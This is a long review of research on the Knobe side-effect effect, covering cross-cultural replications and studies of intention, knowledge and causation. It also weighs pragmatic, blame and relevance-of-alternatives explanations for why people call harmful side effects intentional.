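People may judge a chief differently from a chief executive. The researchers gave the High Chief version to 56 students in Atlanta, and 82% of those who read the harm story first said that he acted intentionally, compared with 14% of those who read the help story first. So the change of title makes no difference to Americans, but rank could still matter, since a High Chief has no authority over students in Atlanta.

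To test the effect of rank, a further experiment had 61 of the participants in Samoa and Vanuatu also read about a commoner in place of the chief. In the help condition, 92% of the Samoans and 89% of the people in Vanuatu said that the chief acted intentionally, but only 42% and 56% said so of the commoner. In the harm condition, rank made no reliable difference. People in these two places thus seem unusually ready to credit a chief with a good result, even after he has said that he doesn't care about it.

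This finding should carry less weight because the researchers did not predict it. They had expected people to be more likely to say that commoners had acted intentionally than that chiefs had. They explained the result by status only after seeing it, so that explanation needs to be tested on new participants. They do mention that on an earlier trip, over a hundred people in the same region also gave a chief more praise than blame, but the researchers forgot to ask those people whether he had acted intentionally.

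Rank seems to matter in the United States too, but there it affects the harm condition. When 60 students in Atlanta read about a co-worker instead of a chief executive, 53% said that the co-worker harmed the environment intentionally, and 15% said that he helped it intentionally. Across the three American groups who read about a chief executive or a High Chief, 83% said that the harm was intentional. A good part of the effect in the chairman case may therefore come from his rank.

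The Bribri villagers also live under a chief, but they leaned towards the usual effect. Robbins and colleagues point out that a stable and highly Westernised central government has considerable influence there, and that its economic aid affects how the villagers manage their land. That may be why they differ from the Samoans, but the sample had only 21 people, so it is too early to explain the result.

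### India and Iran

The evidence from Indian participants is mixed. Knobe and Burra translated the chairman case into Hindi and gave it to 61 Hindi-speaking students from South Asian clubs at Princeton and Yale, who showed the usual effect. Clark, Bauman and colleagues (2017) later compared American participants with Indian participants, whom they tested in either Hindi or English. According to Robbins and colleagues' summary, the Indian participants judged helpful acts to be more intentional than harmful ones.

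Hindi speakers at American universities gave the usual answers in Hindi, so the two studies together suggest that the effect does not depend on language. It seems more likely to depend on people's surroundings or the moral outlook they grew up with. Clark and colleagues also found a weaker effect among religious people, which agrees with the later German result.

A recent study from Iran, Rasouli Manesh's *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, reports that the usual asymmetry did not appear in any of its stories. Rasouli Manesh divided 416 university students among eight harm stories and eight help stories, with 26 students for each. If the stories come in matched pairs, groups of 26 are large enough to reveal a difference as large as Knobe's, so the study's size is not a good reason to dismiss it.

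The statistics are a better reason for doubt. Rasouli Manesh reports highly significant chi-square results for both the harm stories (106.87) and the help stories (39.45). A chi-square test checks whether answers are spread more unevenly than would be expected by chance. Each test covers only one kind of story, so neither shows whether students called harm intentional more often than help, which is the comparison the conclusion depends on. Without the percentages for each kind of story, the study is weak evidence either way.

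In industrial societies, a large majority of adults who read the chairman case call the harm intentional and the help unintentional, and people there make a similar distinction in many other stories with the same plot. This pattern is not universal, although people often claim that it is. The reversal in Samoa needs a larger replication, preferably with stories about chiefs, commoners and company executives in the same villages. If the reversal holds up, a bad outcome cannot be enough on its own to make people say "intentionally", and any explanation of the effect will have to account for what a community expects from the person who acts.

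## Which other judgments depend on whether a side effect is good or bad?

The experiments described so far asked whether someone had acted intentionally. Other researchers used the chairman's story, or similar ones, to ask whether he intended to harm the environment, wanted to, decided to, or knew that he would. If valence affected only what people call intentional, it should not change these answers.

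### Intending the harm

People can also judge whether the chairman intended to harm the environment, which is the closest question to whether he harmed it intentionally. Knobe compared the two questions in *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations* (2004). Participants read either the harm story or the help story and said whether it was the chairman's intention to harm, or help, the environment. For the harm story 29% said yes, and for the help story nobody did, according to Pettit and Knobe's *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment* (2009).

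The gap is therefore 29 points when the question is about the chairman's intention, down from 59 in Knobe's first experiment. This is only a rough measure of the change, because the figure for help had reached zero and could not fall further. The change is clearer in the answers about harm, where most people say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but most deny that harming it was his intention.

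The philosopher Hugh McCann replied in 2005 with an experiment that used only the harm story. In it, 64% said that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, 42% said that he intended to harm it, and 27% said that it was his intention to harm it. Answers differed even between "intend" and "intention", perhaps because "his intention" suggests his main goal.

These figures count against the Simple View, on which a person does something intentionally only if she intends to do it. If the groups who answered the different questions were alike, at least 22% of people would say that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally without intending to. But the figures are also consistent with many people following the Simple View, including those who would say that he both intended the harm and caused it intentionally.

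McCann's experiment had no help story, so it can't show whether valence affects "intend". The psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this with 21 stories about side effects, each in a morally good and a morally bad version. In all 21, people agreed more strongly that the agent "intended" the side effect when it was bad. If valence made no difference and each story were equally likely to get higher ratings in either version, all 21 would get higher ratings in the bad version only about once in two million attempts.

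Morality therefore seems to affect people's use of both "intentionally" and "intention", not just "intentionally", as Knobe and Burra suggested. Its effect on "intention" is easy to miss when most people answer no in both conditions.

### Wanting, deciding and favouring

The psychologists David Tannenbaum, Peter Ditto and David Pizarro asked people whether the chairman had a desire to harm or help the environment. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 3.4 for harm and 1.6 for help. Both averages are below the midpoint, so people tended to deny that he had either desire, but they denied the desire to help more firmly. The chairman says in both versions of the story that he doesn't care at all, so the difference is odd if people were only reporting what they had read.

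Pettit and Knobe found the same pattern for decisions. In their study, 37 philosophy students at the University of North Carolina each read one of the two stories and rated whether the chairman "decided to" harm or help the environment. The average rating was 4.6 for harm and 2.7 for help, again out of 7. The sample was small, but the difference was statistically significant.

They then wrote a new story, about a chain of coffee shops, for another 62 students. An assistant manager argues for a new way of preparing coffee. In one version it will mean more work for the employees and make them very unhappy, and in the other it will mean less work and make them very happy. In both, he says this should not be the managers' concern and their goal should be profit. Students were more willing to say he "advocated" making the employees do more work (an average of 4.1) than less work (2.8), and more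 willing to say he was "in favor of" it (3.8 and 2.6).

The coffee story is a less convincing test than the chairman's. A reader could easily assume that the new procedure is profitable because the employees work harder. In that case the extra work is a means to the profit, and someone who favours a plan usually favours the means it depends on.

Knobe also found an asymmetry in people's use of "in order to", which normally links a means to a goal. The woman in the drilling example makes holes in order to put up a shelf, but it would be strange to say that she wakes her neighbour in order to do so. Yet people are more willing to say that the chairman harmed the environment in order to increase profits than that he helped it for that purpose. According to Cova, the wider finding is that people's evaluation of an act affects whether they see it as a means or a side effect.

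If so, readers may not agree that the harm and help stories both contain a side effect. Researchers define a side effect by the agent's goals and plans, which they hold constant while varying the outcome. But the outcome may change how readers understand the plan.

### Knowing what will happen

The chairman's attitude is partly open to interpretation, because readers can doubt his claim that he doesn't care or read something into his willingness to go ahead. His knowledge seems less open to interpretation, because both forecasts are definite and come true.

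Beebe and Buckwalter, in *The epistemic side-effect effect* (2010), asked whether the chairman *knew* that the programme would harm or help the environment. When the effect was good, people were less likely to say that he knew. The difference was about 0.74 standard deviations.

Later studies usually find the same effect. *Epistemic Side-Effect Effect* (Maćkiewicz, Kuś and colleagues, 2022) combined 98 comparisons involving 12,568 respondents and found an average difference of 0.64 standard deviations. In the 16 comparisons that stayed closest to the chairman's story, the average was 0.85. Some small studies had reported suspiciously large effects, but adjusting for this reduced the two averages only to 0.52 and 0.66.

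Maćkiewicz and colleagues found no reliable difference in the size of the asymmetry between stories that gave the side effect a low probability and other stories. This counts against the suspicion that people think a forecast of harm is more certain to come true than a forecast of help. The asymmetry was larger when the bad outcome broke a moral norm than when it broke another kind of norm. It was smaller, at 0.31 standard deviations, when the question was whether someone other than the agent knew what would happen. So part of the effect seems to depend on judging the person who acts, although results for third parties varied a lot between studies.

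*Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) reports that the knowledge asymmetry persisted in three experiments designed to reduce slips in judgment. Such slips were a possible explanation because both chairmen plainly heard the forecast. In one experiment, participants saw the harm and help cases together. In another, they took a test that measures how readily people think past a tempting first answer. In the third, they read an explanation of both the knowledge asymmetry and the side-effect effect. Participants who changed their minds tended to change their answers about help, which is evidence against the view that the mistake lies in the answers about harm.

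### Causing a problem

Morality also affects judgments that don't concern anyone's state of mind. In a story by Knobe and the philosopher Ben Fraser, a receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them. Professors are supposed to buy their own, but they take them too. One morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but there are no pens left.

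People mostly name the professor as the cause of the problem, even though the receptionist would have had a pen if either the professor or the assistant had left one. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015), in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, repeated the experiment with about 400 people, who rated their agreement from 1 to 7. Agreement averaged 5.2 that the professor caused the problem and 2.5 that the assistant did.

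A professor and an assistant differ in more than their right to take pens, so the researchers also compared a professor who was allowed to take the pens with one who was not. Agreement that the professor caused the problem averaged 4.8 when he broke the rule and 2.4 when he did not.

Unlike in the chairman case, the outcome in the pens case, a shortage of pens, is equally bad in both conditions, and only the rule changes. The case is therefore evidence that breaking a norm affects causal judgments, rather than evidence about good and bad side effects. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe argued in 2009 that people generally use norms to choose a cause from the many things an outcome depends on. On their account, people think about how things would have gone if everyone had behaved as they should, and pick out the departure from the norm as the cause.

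The wording allows a simpler explanation, because "Professor Smith caused the problem" can mean either that the problem depended on him or that it was his fault. Blame could also affect the other judgments. In some of the models that Guglielmo (2015) reviews in *Moral judgment as information processing*, moral judgments shape how people perceive causes and mental states.

### Better alternatives

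Hitchcock and Knobe's idea about causes can be extended to other judgments. Phillips and colleagues propose that many of these judgments depend on comparing what happened with what might have happened instead. People treat only some of these alternatives as relevant. When a group gives a terrible presentation, one relevant alternative is that they prepared for longer. The presentation also would not have happened without gravity, but nobody says that gravity caused the failure, because people do not consider a world without gravity a relevant alternative.

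According to Phillips and colleagues, morality influences these judgments by affecting which alternatives seem relevant, and people find an alternative more relevant when it replaces something bad with something good. When a man insults a homeless person, for example, it seems relevant that he could have helped, but if he helps, it hardly matters that he could have insulted the person. Phillips and Cushman develop a related idea in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible* (2017), whose title states their main claim.

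The same tendency would affect different judgments in different ways. When the professor breaks the rule by taking the pen, people consider that the receptionist would have had one if he had left it alone, so his act looks like the cause. If he was allowed to take the pen, that alternative seems less relevant, and his act looks less like the cause.

For the chairman, the relevant alternatives are other attitudes he could have had. In the harm story, he could have wanted to avoid the damage, and in the help story, he could have wanted to improve the environment. This contrast, which Knobe described to Yale Scientific, makes the same indifference look willing in the harm story and unwilling in the help story. The explanation would extend easily to wanting, deciding and being in favour, which also depend on the agent's attitude.

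Phillips and colleagues tested the proposal on four judgments. Two were whether the chairman acted intentionally and whether the professor caused the problem. The third was whether a captain was forced to throw his wife, or in the other version her expensive cargo, overboard to lighten his ship in a storm. The fourth was whether a doctor who disconnected a dying homeless man from a respirator ended the man's life or allowed it to end. In one version the doctor wants to spare the man indignity, and in the other he calls the man a bum who is wasting the doctor's time. The doctor's motives therefore differ between versions, unlike the chairman's.

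The experiment on each judgment had about 400 participants. Before making the judgment, they read a short conversation in which one person mentions an alternative and another dismisses it as irrelevant, and rated how much they agreed with the dismissal. In the chairman case, the alternative was that he could have wanted to avoid harming (or helping) the environment. Its average relevance rating was 5.5 out of 7 in the harm condition and 3.4 in the help condition. Participants also rated the alternative as more relevant in the morally bad version of each of the other three stories.

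This experiment also helps with two earlier worries about the chairman case. The forecast used "and" in both conditions, and nobody rated blame or praise before answering the question about intention. The average ratings for "intentionally" were still 6.0 for harm and 1.9 for help, so the side-effect effect does not require different wording in the forecast or earlier ratings of blame or praise.

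The ratings of relevance are weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism. The researchers estimated how much of the effect of morality passed through these ratings. For "intentionally", it was between 0.12 and 0.48 points of a 4.1-point gap, or at most about an eighth. The share was larger for causation, between 0.44 and 0.88 points of a 2.4-point gap. Phillips and colleagues suggest that their unfamiliar measure may have captured people's sense of relevance poorly, which would make the share look too small. But in all four cases the data also fitted the reverse order, in which people first judge, for example, that the chairman acted intentionally and then find the alternative relevant.

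To establish the order of cause and effect, the researchers had new participants think about alternatives in stories where nobody did anything wrong. In one story, the professor was allowed to take the pen. Participants who wrote about what else he could have done agreed more that he had caused the problem than those who only summarised the story (3.0 against 2.3). The same exercise made participants less inclined to think the captain had been forced and more inclined to think the well-meaning doctor had ended the man's life.

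In the chairman story, the researchers replaced the effect on the environment with a neutral side effect, a slightly older group of customers. People who imagined that he had wanted to avoid this change gave "intentionally" an average rating of 3.5, compared with 2.8 from people who imagined that he had wanted it. This difference is in the predicted direction, but it is less than a sixth of the difference between harm and help.

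Sytsma (2023), in *Resituating the Relevance of Alternatives for Attributions*, grants that this evidence looks compelling but challenges it in the case of causation. The exercise may not have been morally neutral. A person who has just written a paragraph about what else the professor could have done may start to feel that he *should* have done it. The exercise would then work by making his behaviour seem worse, and the relevance of the alternatives might have no separate effect. The experiment can't rule this out because participants did not rate whether he had done anything wrong.

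A fifth experiment comes closer to separating relevance from mere attention, but it has the same weakness. A star football player fails Professor Smith's chemistry class. Some of the 250 participants described what would have happened if the professor had given clearer lectures and extra help, and others what would have happened if he had added 30 points to each of this one student's marks. Those who considered better teaching agreed more that the professor was part of the cause (2.4 against 1.5), even though they mentioned less often that the student would have passed. Thinking about a way to prevent the failure was evidently not enough to produce the higher rating. But the professor's usual teaching also looks lazy compared with extra help and decent compared with favouritism, which could explain the difference.

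Phillips and colleagues do not claim to explain every effect of morality. They mention an experiment by Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske in which people saw the same list of expenses but estimated a higher total when the person who caused them seemed more blameworthy. Estimating a total doesn't require people to consider alternatives. Phillips and colleagues also leave judgments about knowledge for future research. It is less clear which alternative would matter for those judgments, since both chairmen have already heard the forecast.

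### Comparing the sizes

The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7, except for intention, where it gives the percentage who said yes. The fourth column gives the difference in standard deviations. For deciding, advocating and being in favour, this difference is estimated from the published test results.

| Judgment | Bad version | Good or neutral version | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
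| Acted intentionally | 6.0 | 1.9 | 3.2 | Phillips and colleagues |
| Was forced to act | 2.5 | 5.6 | 2.0 | Phillips and colleagues |
| Caused the problem | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | Phillips and colleagues |
| Ended a life rather than allowed it to end | 4.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 | Phillips and colleagues |
| Decided to | 4.6 | 2.7 | about 0.8 | Pettit and Knobe |
| Advocated | 4.1 | 2.8 | about 0.5, with the next row | Pettit and Knobe |
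| Was in favour of | 3.8 | 2.6 | about 0.5, with the row above | Pettit and Knobe |
| Had a desire to | 3.4 | 1.6 | – | Pettit and Knobe |
| Had the intention to | 29% | 0% | – | Pettit and Knobe |
| Knew | – | – | 0.64 overall, 0.85 in close replications | Maćkiewicz and colleagues |

Small differences between the rows mean little, because estimates for the same question can vary widely. *Many Labs 2* found an effect on "intentionally" only a little over half as large as the one in the table. For deciding, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.5. Even so, whether a side effect is good or bad seems to affect judgments of "intentionally" a good deal more than judgments of "knew".

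Pettit and Knobe see nothing special about "intentionally". They suggest that bad outcomes make people more willing to apply all these words by changing the default against which people measure the agent's attitude. In their view, "intentionally" stands out only because people are close to undecided about whether neutral side effects are intentional, so a small shift in either direction is enough to produce a yes or a no. This explains why the asymmetry was easiest to notice with "intentionally", but not why the difference is larger than for knowledge. Something particular to "intentionally" may add to a more general effect.

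Knobe argues that because the pattern is so broad, we should look for a single explanation, which is now known as the argument from unification. The philosopher Frank Hindriks denies that one explanation can cover all the cases. Cova takes a middle position, accepting that similar patterns can have different sources but holding that wanting and choosing are so closely tied to acting intentionally that a explanation of the side-effect effect is better if it covers them too. That seems right, and any theory should do at least this much. A theory based on some peculiarity of the word "intentionally" might explain why the asymmetry is unusually large for that word, but it would be incomplete, because it wouldn't explain why people also find it easier to say that the chairman wanted the harm, decided on it or knew it was coming.

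## Do people say "intentionally" only because they want to blame?

All these findings depend on what people say about the chairman. People who think he behaved disgracefully may call the harm intentional because they want to blame him, even though it isn't intentional by the concept they normally use. If so, the Simple View, or Malle and Knobe's five components, could still describe that concept correctly. The harm story would show only that people's answers don't reliably reflect the concept when they want to condemn someone.

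The philosophers Adams and Steadman, who doubt that surveys like Knobe's can capture the folk concept, suggested in 2004 that people say the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, although they don't believe it, because denying it would imply that he is not much to blame. We usually draw the same conclusion about the woman with the drill if a friend says that she didn't wake her neighbour intentionally. When the chairman helps the environment, there is nothing to excuse, so people say what they believe, which is that he didn't help it intentionally. This is the pragmatic account, named after pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words.

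On the blame account, people sincerely believe that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only because they want to blame him. Díaz, Viciana and Gomila (2017), in *Cold Side-Effect Effect*, trace this account to the philosopher Thomas Nadelhoffer, who built on a model by the psychologist Mark Alicke. According to Alicke, we blame people for what they seem to have controlled, and control depends on how closely a person's state of mind, his action and the outcome fit together. In theory, we check the fit before deciding how much to blame him, but Alicke thinks we often react badly to the person or the outcome at once and then read the evidence to support that reaction. Someone who already wants to blame the chairman will see a closer fit between the chairman's state of mind and the damage than the story justifies.

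The two accounts predict different answers from people who can condemn the chairman in other words. If people call the harm intentional only to avoid excusing him, they should stop once they have said that he is to blame, but if the wish to blame has changed what they believe, they should continue. The blame account also predicts that anything that strengthens the wish to blame should make the harm seem more intentional, and that careful thought should make it seem less intentional if it corrects the first reaction.

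### Giving people another way to condemn him

Knobe accepted that his first experiments could not rule out the pragmatic account, so he looked for a question that people could answer either way without excusing anybody. We normally say that a person did something "in order to" achieve a goal only if he did it intentionally. If a man trips on his way to the fridge, we don't say that he tripped in order to get a beer. Knobe therefore asked 77 people in a Manhattan park how it sounded to say that the chairman harmed, or helped, the environment in order to increase profits. On a scale from −3 (wrong) to +3 (right), the average was 0.6 for harm and −1.0 for help.

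Saying that a sentence sounds odd does not excuse the chairman, so the pragmatic account does not explain this difference. But 0.6 is close to the middle of the scale, whereas in a second experiment with 63 people, 87% of those asked said that he harmed the environment intentionally. The wish not to excuse him could still explain why people are so much more definite about "intentionally".

A more direct test is to let people condemn the chairman and see whether they still call the harm intentional. Ordinary surveys already do this to some extent. The German survey, for instance, asked about blame first, and people still called the harm intentional. Earlier experiments designed to remove the pressure, including one by Adams and Steadman, had also failed to eliminate the effect. In *How to cancel the Knobe effect*, Lindauer and Southwood (2021) argued that those experiments had not let people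 condemn the chairman strongly enough.

In one study, one group read the harm story and rated how far they agreed with a long statement that the chairman didn't intentionally harm the environment, but that he knowingly harmed it, is morally responsible and should be blamed. Two other groups, one reading the harm story and the other the help story, rated only a plain denial that he acted intentionally. As usual, people accepted the plain denial more readily for help than for harm. But agreement with the long statement about harm did not differ significantly from agreement with the plain denial about help. People seemed willing to say that the chairman had not harmed the environment intentionally once they could also blame him.

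But the long statement contains four claims, and only one is about acting intentionally. People who agreed with it may have been agreeing with the other three. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler raised this objection in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?* and tested it in three studies, all using the harm story.

In their first study, 67 people ranked four statements by how much they agreed with them. The statements covered every combination of answers to two questions: whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and whether he did so knowingly and was responsible and to blame. This let participants blame him without calling the harm intentional. Even so, 52.2% ranked "intentional and responsible" first, while 20.9% ranked "not intentional but responsible" first, the statement that the pragmatic account favours.

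The remaining 27% put first a statement denying that the chairman knowingly harmed the environment, although in the story the vice-president had told him about the harm. Some of these people had probably lost track of the negatives or misread the instructions. Such confusion makes the percentages less precise, but it would not by itself favour "intentional and responsible", since people answering at random would choose each of the four statements equally often.

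The third study replaced the long combined statements with two separate ones, which 54 people rated in the same order. The first was that the chairman knowingly harmed the environment and should be blamed, and the second was that he intentionally harmed it. The pragmatic account predicts that most people will agree with the first and disagree with the second, but no participant did. Because the sample was small, the true proportion could still be around one in twenty, which is far below the predicted majority.

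The fixed order is a possible weakness, because people who have just agreed that the chairman knowingly did harm may feel they should be consistent and condemn him again. But order can't explain the results of the first study, where people saw all the statements together. The two studies make it very unlikely that most people privately think the harm was unintentional and say otherwise only to avoid excusing it.

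### Agreeing with both statements

In the second study, Sytsma and colleagues asked 250 people to rate the same four statements from −3 to 3. Fifty rated all four together, and the rest rated one each. If people agree with "intentional and responsible" only because they have no better way to condemn the chairman, they should agree with it less when "not intentional but responsible" appears beside it. The ratings were almost the same whether people saw the statements together or alone, which is further evidence against the pragmatic account.

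Of the 50 people who saw all four statements, 80% agreed that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and was responsible. But half of the 50 agreed with this and also agreed that he did not harm it intentionally but was responsible. They were not simply agreeing with everything, since only 10% agreed both that he harmed it intentionally and was responsible and that he neither harmed it intentionally nor was responsible.

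The pragmatic account does not explain this result. Someone who believed that the harm wasn't intentional could condemn the chairman without saying that it was, so it is hard to see why she would agree with both claims. The result is just as much a problem for the view that people sincerely regard the harm as intentional, because people who regard it that way should reject the claim that it wasn't. The blame account doesn't help either, since a wish to blame might explain why someone comes to believe that the harm was intentional, but not why she then agrees that it wasn't.

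One suggestion is that people read "did not intentionally harm" as "did not *merely* intentionally harm". We sometimes use "not" this way, as in "The soup isn't warm, it's boiling." The participants would mean that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and, worse, knew exactly what he was doing. The grammar counts against this reading, because "The soup isn't warm, but it's boiling" sounds wrong and the statement about the chairman has the same form. The reading also doesn't explain why people in the ranking study would prefer "intentional and responsible" if the two statements meant much the same to them. Sytsma and colleagues disagree among themselves about how serious the grammatical problem is. They also consider whether "intentionally" has a narrower and a wider sense, and whether people switch between these senses from one statement to the other.

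These ratings may instead reflect partial agreement. Most readers accept three of the four claims in "not intentional but responsible", so they may well agree mildly with the whole statement. That would explain why average agreement with it was above the midpoint but lower than for "intentional and responsible". It would also explain why few people agreed that the chairman acted intentionally but was not responsible, since most of the claims in that statement seem false. Partial agreement could also explain Lindauer and Southwood's result. Researchers could test this by asking people which parts of a statement they agree with.

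### Anger and blame

None of these studies counts against the blame account, because if a wish to blame distorts people's judgment, they should keep calling the harm intentional. Many researchers have instead tested the account by looking at emotion, on the assumption that people blame the chairman because he makes them angry or upset.

In 2006, Liane Young and colleagues tested people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who show weak emotional responses in many tasks. These patients gave the usual answers about the chairman, and Young and colleagues concluded that emotion plays no part in the side-effect effect, or at least not the kind of emotion that depends on this brain area. Adolescents with psychopathic traits, whose emotions are also blunted in some respects, show the effect too. But Díaz and colleagues point out that people in both groups still get angry, often more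 than other people do, and anger is the emotion earlier research had linked most closely to blame.

In a first test of whether anger matters, 141 people filled out a questionnaire about how easily they lose their temper and read one version of the chairman case. Hot-tempered people called the harm slightly less intentional (a correlation of −0.27), the opposite of what we would expect if anger drove the judgment.

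In a second experiment, 238 people wrote either about something that had made them extremely angry or about their last trip to buy groceries. They then read both versions of the chairman case and rated how intentionally the chairman had acted in each, on a 21-point scale. The median gap between a person's two ratings was 16 points after writing about anger and 17 after writing about groceries. Anger had little room to increase the ratings for harm, since at least half of each group gave the highest rating. A third experiment therefore used two stories in which the agent has a better aim than profit. In one, a city planner fights pollution knowing that his plan will raise unemployment. The ratings for harm were well short of the maximum, but they did not differ reliably between people who had written about anger, amusement or groceries.

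These experiments are good evidence that being in an angry mood makes little difference, but weaker evidence about anger at the chairman. The memory used to make participants angry had nothing to do with him, and it didn't make them very angry. At the end of the second experiment, those who had written about anger rated their current anger at a median of 1 on a scale from 0 to 8. The anger also didn't make them hold the chairman more accountable, so the experiments cannot show how wanting to blame someone more affects judgments of intention. Díaz and colleagues accept this limit and conclude only that anger does not drive the effect.

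Ngo, Kelly and colleagues (2015), in *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality*, reached a different conclusion about emotion. They asked 386 people how strongly they reacted to the outcome of each story, and people who reacted more strongly to the harm also called it more intentional. But the link was weak. Based on the published test result, reaction strength accounted for less than 3% of the variation in answers about harm. There was no reliable link for help.

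The same participants read about a chairman who doesn't care that his plan will turn a product yellow. They had almost no emotional reaction to the colour change, but they still rated it as more intentional than helping the environment, which provoked a stronger reaction. So the side-effect effect can't come entirely from strong feelings that make outcomes look intentional.

Ngo and colleagues therefore proposed that emotion makes people call harm intentional, while beliefs about how common the behaviour is make them deny that help is intentional. They tested this with 40 pairs of stories and a brain scanner, and analysed data from 16 people. After the scan, participants rated their emotional reaction to each outcome, how common the behaviour was and how much blame or credit the agent deserved. The worse the harm made them feel, the more intentional they had called it. Their feelings about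 help made no difference, but they had rated help as less intentional when they thought the behaviour was rare. Ngo and colleagues think this happens because people dislike a man who doesn't care about doing good and so refuse him any credit. In a separate survey, 76% of those who read the help story had a negative attitude towards him.

The scans seemed to support the claim about harm. People with more activity in the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion, reported feeling worse about the harm and called it more intentional. Ngo and colleagues used this finding to answer the study of patients, arguing that the patients' undamaged amygdalas might have produced the necessary emotion.

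This is weak evidence for several reasons. Sixteen people are very few for comparing one person's brain with another's. The researchers also first picked out the points in the amygdala where activity rose with ratings of intention, so it is not surprising that activity there was related to the ratings. The amygdala responds to things other than emotion, including anything new. Díaz and colleagues also object that when people say how harming the environment makes them feel, they may only mean that they think it is bad.

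The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns anger from another source and the other concerns reactions to the story itself. Neither shows that feelings about the chairman cause people to call the harm intentional. But the blame account doesn't require emotion. Alicke himself distinguishes a negative evaluation from an emotional reaction, and a reader can think badly of the chairman without feeling much.

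In all three experiments by Díaz and colleagues, people who held the agent more responsible for the harm also called it more intentional, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.68. As with the similar link in the German survey, blame could have led people to call the harm intentional, or seeing it as intentional could have led them to blame. Ngo and colleagues compared the two orders in their scanner data, and the model in which emotion led to blame and blame led to judgments of intention fit better. But their participants rated blame after they had judged intention, so those ratings may partly reflect the earlier answers. A statistical model of such data can't establish the order in which people formed their opinions.

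### Thinking it over

If blame is a quick reaction that people can correct, they should call the harm more intentional when they have less chance to think. *The Dual Process model* (Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 195 people in Italy each judged eight stories with either bad or good side effects. To keep their minds busy, some had to remember a pattern of dots while they answered. The second experiment, with 233 people, added a six-second time limit for those remembering dots.

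The extra task made no reliable difference to the ratings for harm in either experiment, but it made people rate help as less intentional. In the first experiment, the average rating for help on a scale from 0 to 7 was 3.3 without dots and 2.1 with them. In the second, it was 2.8 without dots and between 1.7 and 1.9 with them.

Zucchelli and colleagues suggest that the ratings for harm were already so high that they could hardly rise. This is not very convincing, because the average for harm without dots in the second experiment was 5.0 and could still have risen by two points. The researchers also excluded people who made too many mistakes with the dots or ran out of time. These people all came from the busy groups, so those who remained in those groups may have been unusually careful or quick.

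Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti, Zucchelli and colleagues (2026), in *How does reasoning influence intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?*, found the opposite pattern when they measured how people normally think instead of interfering with their thinking. They gave 172 students questionnaires about how much they enjoy analysing problems and how open they are to evidence against their beliefs. Half of the students judged stories about harm and the other half judged stories about help, either before or after the questionnaires. Students who scored higher on either questionnaire called harm less intentional (correlations of −0.34 and −0.32), and so did those who took longer to answer (−0.41). The researchers found no significant relation between any of these measures and judgments about help.

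Slow answers and lower ratings may share a cause. A student who finds the story a borderline case will probably take longer and choose a number nearer the middle. It is also risky to conclude much from the difference between harm and help, because with fewer than a hundred students in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest correlation for help.

Earlier results on reflective people are also inconsistent. In 2011, Pinillos and colleagues reported a weaker side-effect effect among people who did well on a test that requires rejecting a tempting wrong answer. Ngo and colleagues could not reproduce this, although their groups had only about 70 people each. They did find that as participants worked through 30 stories, ratings for harm fell and ratings for help rose. These changes were small, and probably closed about a fifth of the gap between the two by the end.

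| What varied | Ratings for harm | Ratings for help | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dots to remember, instead of dots | No reliable difference | Higher | Zucchelli and colleagues |
| No dots or time limit, instead of both | No reliable difference | Higher | Zucchelli and colleagues |
| More reflective style, slower answers | Lower | No significant relation | Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues |
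| More stories already judged | Lower | Higher | Ngo and colleagues |

The studies disagree about which ratings change, but every change in the table narrows the gap between harm and help, so thinking seems to weaken the side-effect effect a little. Of these changes, the blame account predicts only the lower ratings for harm. A wish to blame can't explain why people with free minds are more willing to say that the agent *helped* intentionally. They may be giving more weight to his knowledge of what would happen, as they should on Bentham's account.

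The lower ratings for harm don't prove that the higher ones were mistakes. Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues treat "not intentional" as the less biased answer because the agent didn't aim at the harm. But the dispute is about whether people must aim at an outcome to bring it about intentionally. Reflective students may apply the ordinary concept more accurately than others, or they may be more inclined to adopt a strict definition.

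The blame account therefore remains possible but has little direct support. A proper test would make people more or less eager to blame the chairman without changing what he knows, what he says or what happens to the environment. Inducing anger was a reasonable attempt, but it did not change how much people blamed him. Changing the story would be easier, but changes that make the chairman look worse usually also give people new evidence about his attitude.

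## Which feature of the harmful case makes it seem intentional?

If people sincerely call the harm intentional, and not because they want to blame the chairman, they must be responding to something in the harm story that the help story lacks. Knobe thinks that this feature is the badness of the outcome, and that moral judgment is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. Other researchers point to something that usually comes with a bad outcome, such as the chairman accepting a drawback, breaking a norm, ignoring a reason to stop, or revealing his character.

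### A default that moves

Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action: Philosophical and Experimental Issues*, sets out an earlier version of Knobe's theory, published in 2006, as a short series of questions. People first ask whether the outcome is good or bad. They call a bad outcome intentional as long as the agent foresaw it, but they don't call a good outcome intentional if it is only a side effect. Knobe thought the concept of intentional action might work this way because we blame people for harm they knowingly cause, but praise them only for good they try to do.

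This version can't explain how people judge an agent who regrets the harm. Hindriks's *Normativity in Action* collects several such results. In an experiment by Guglielmo and Malle, 87% of participants said that the chairman in the usual story harmed the environment intentionally, but only 40% said so of a chairman who thought the harm unfortunate. In another experiment, only 29% said that a city planner who felt terrible about increasing unemployment had done it intentionally. Both the regretful chairman and the planner foresaw the harm, so if people followed this procedure, they should have judged it intentional.

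Pettit and Knobe placed the agent's attitude on a scale from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. People compare his attitude with a default, roughly the attitude they think anyone should have. Pettit and Knobe liken this to judging drinks. People may call a room-temperature coffee cold and a room-temperature beer warm, because coffee is supposed to be hot and beer cold.

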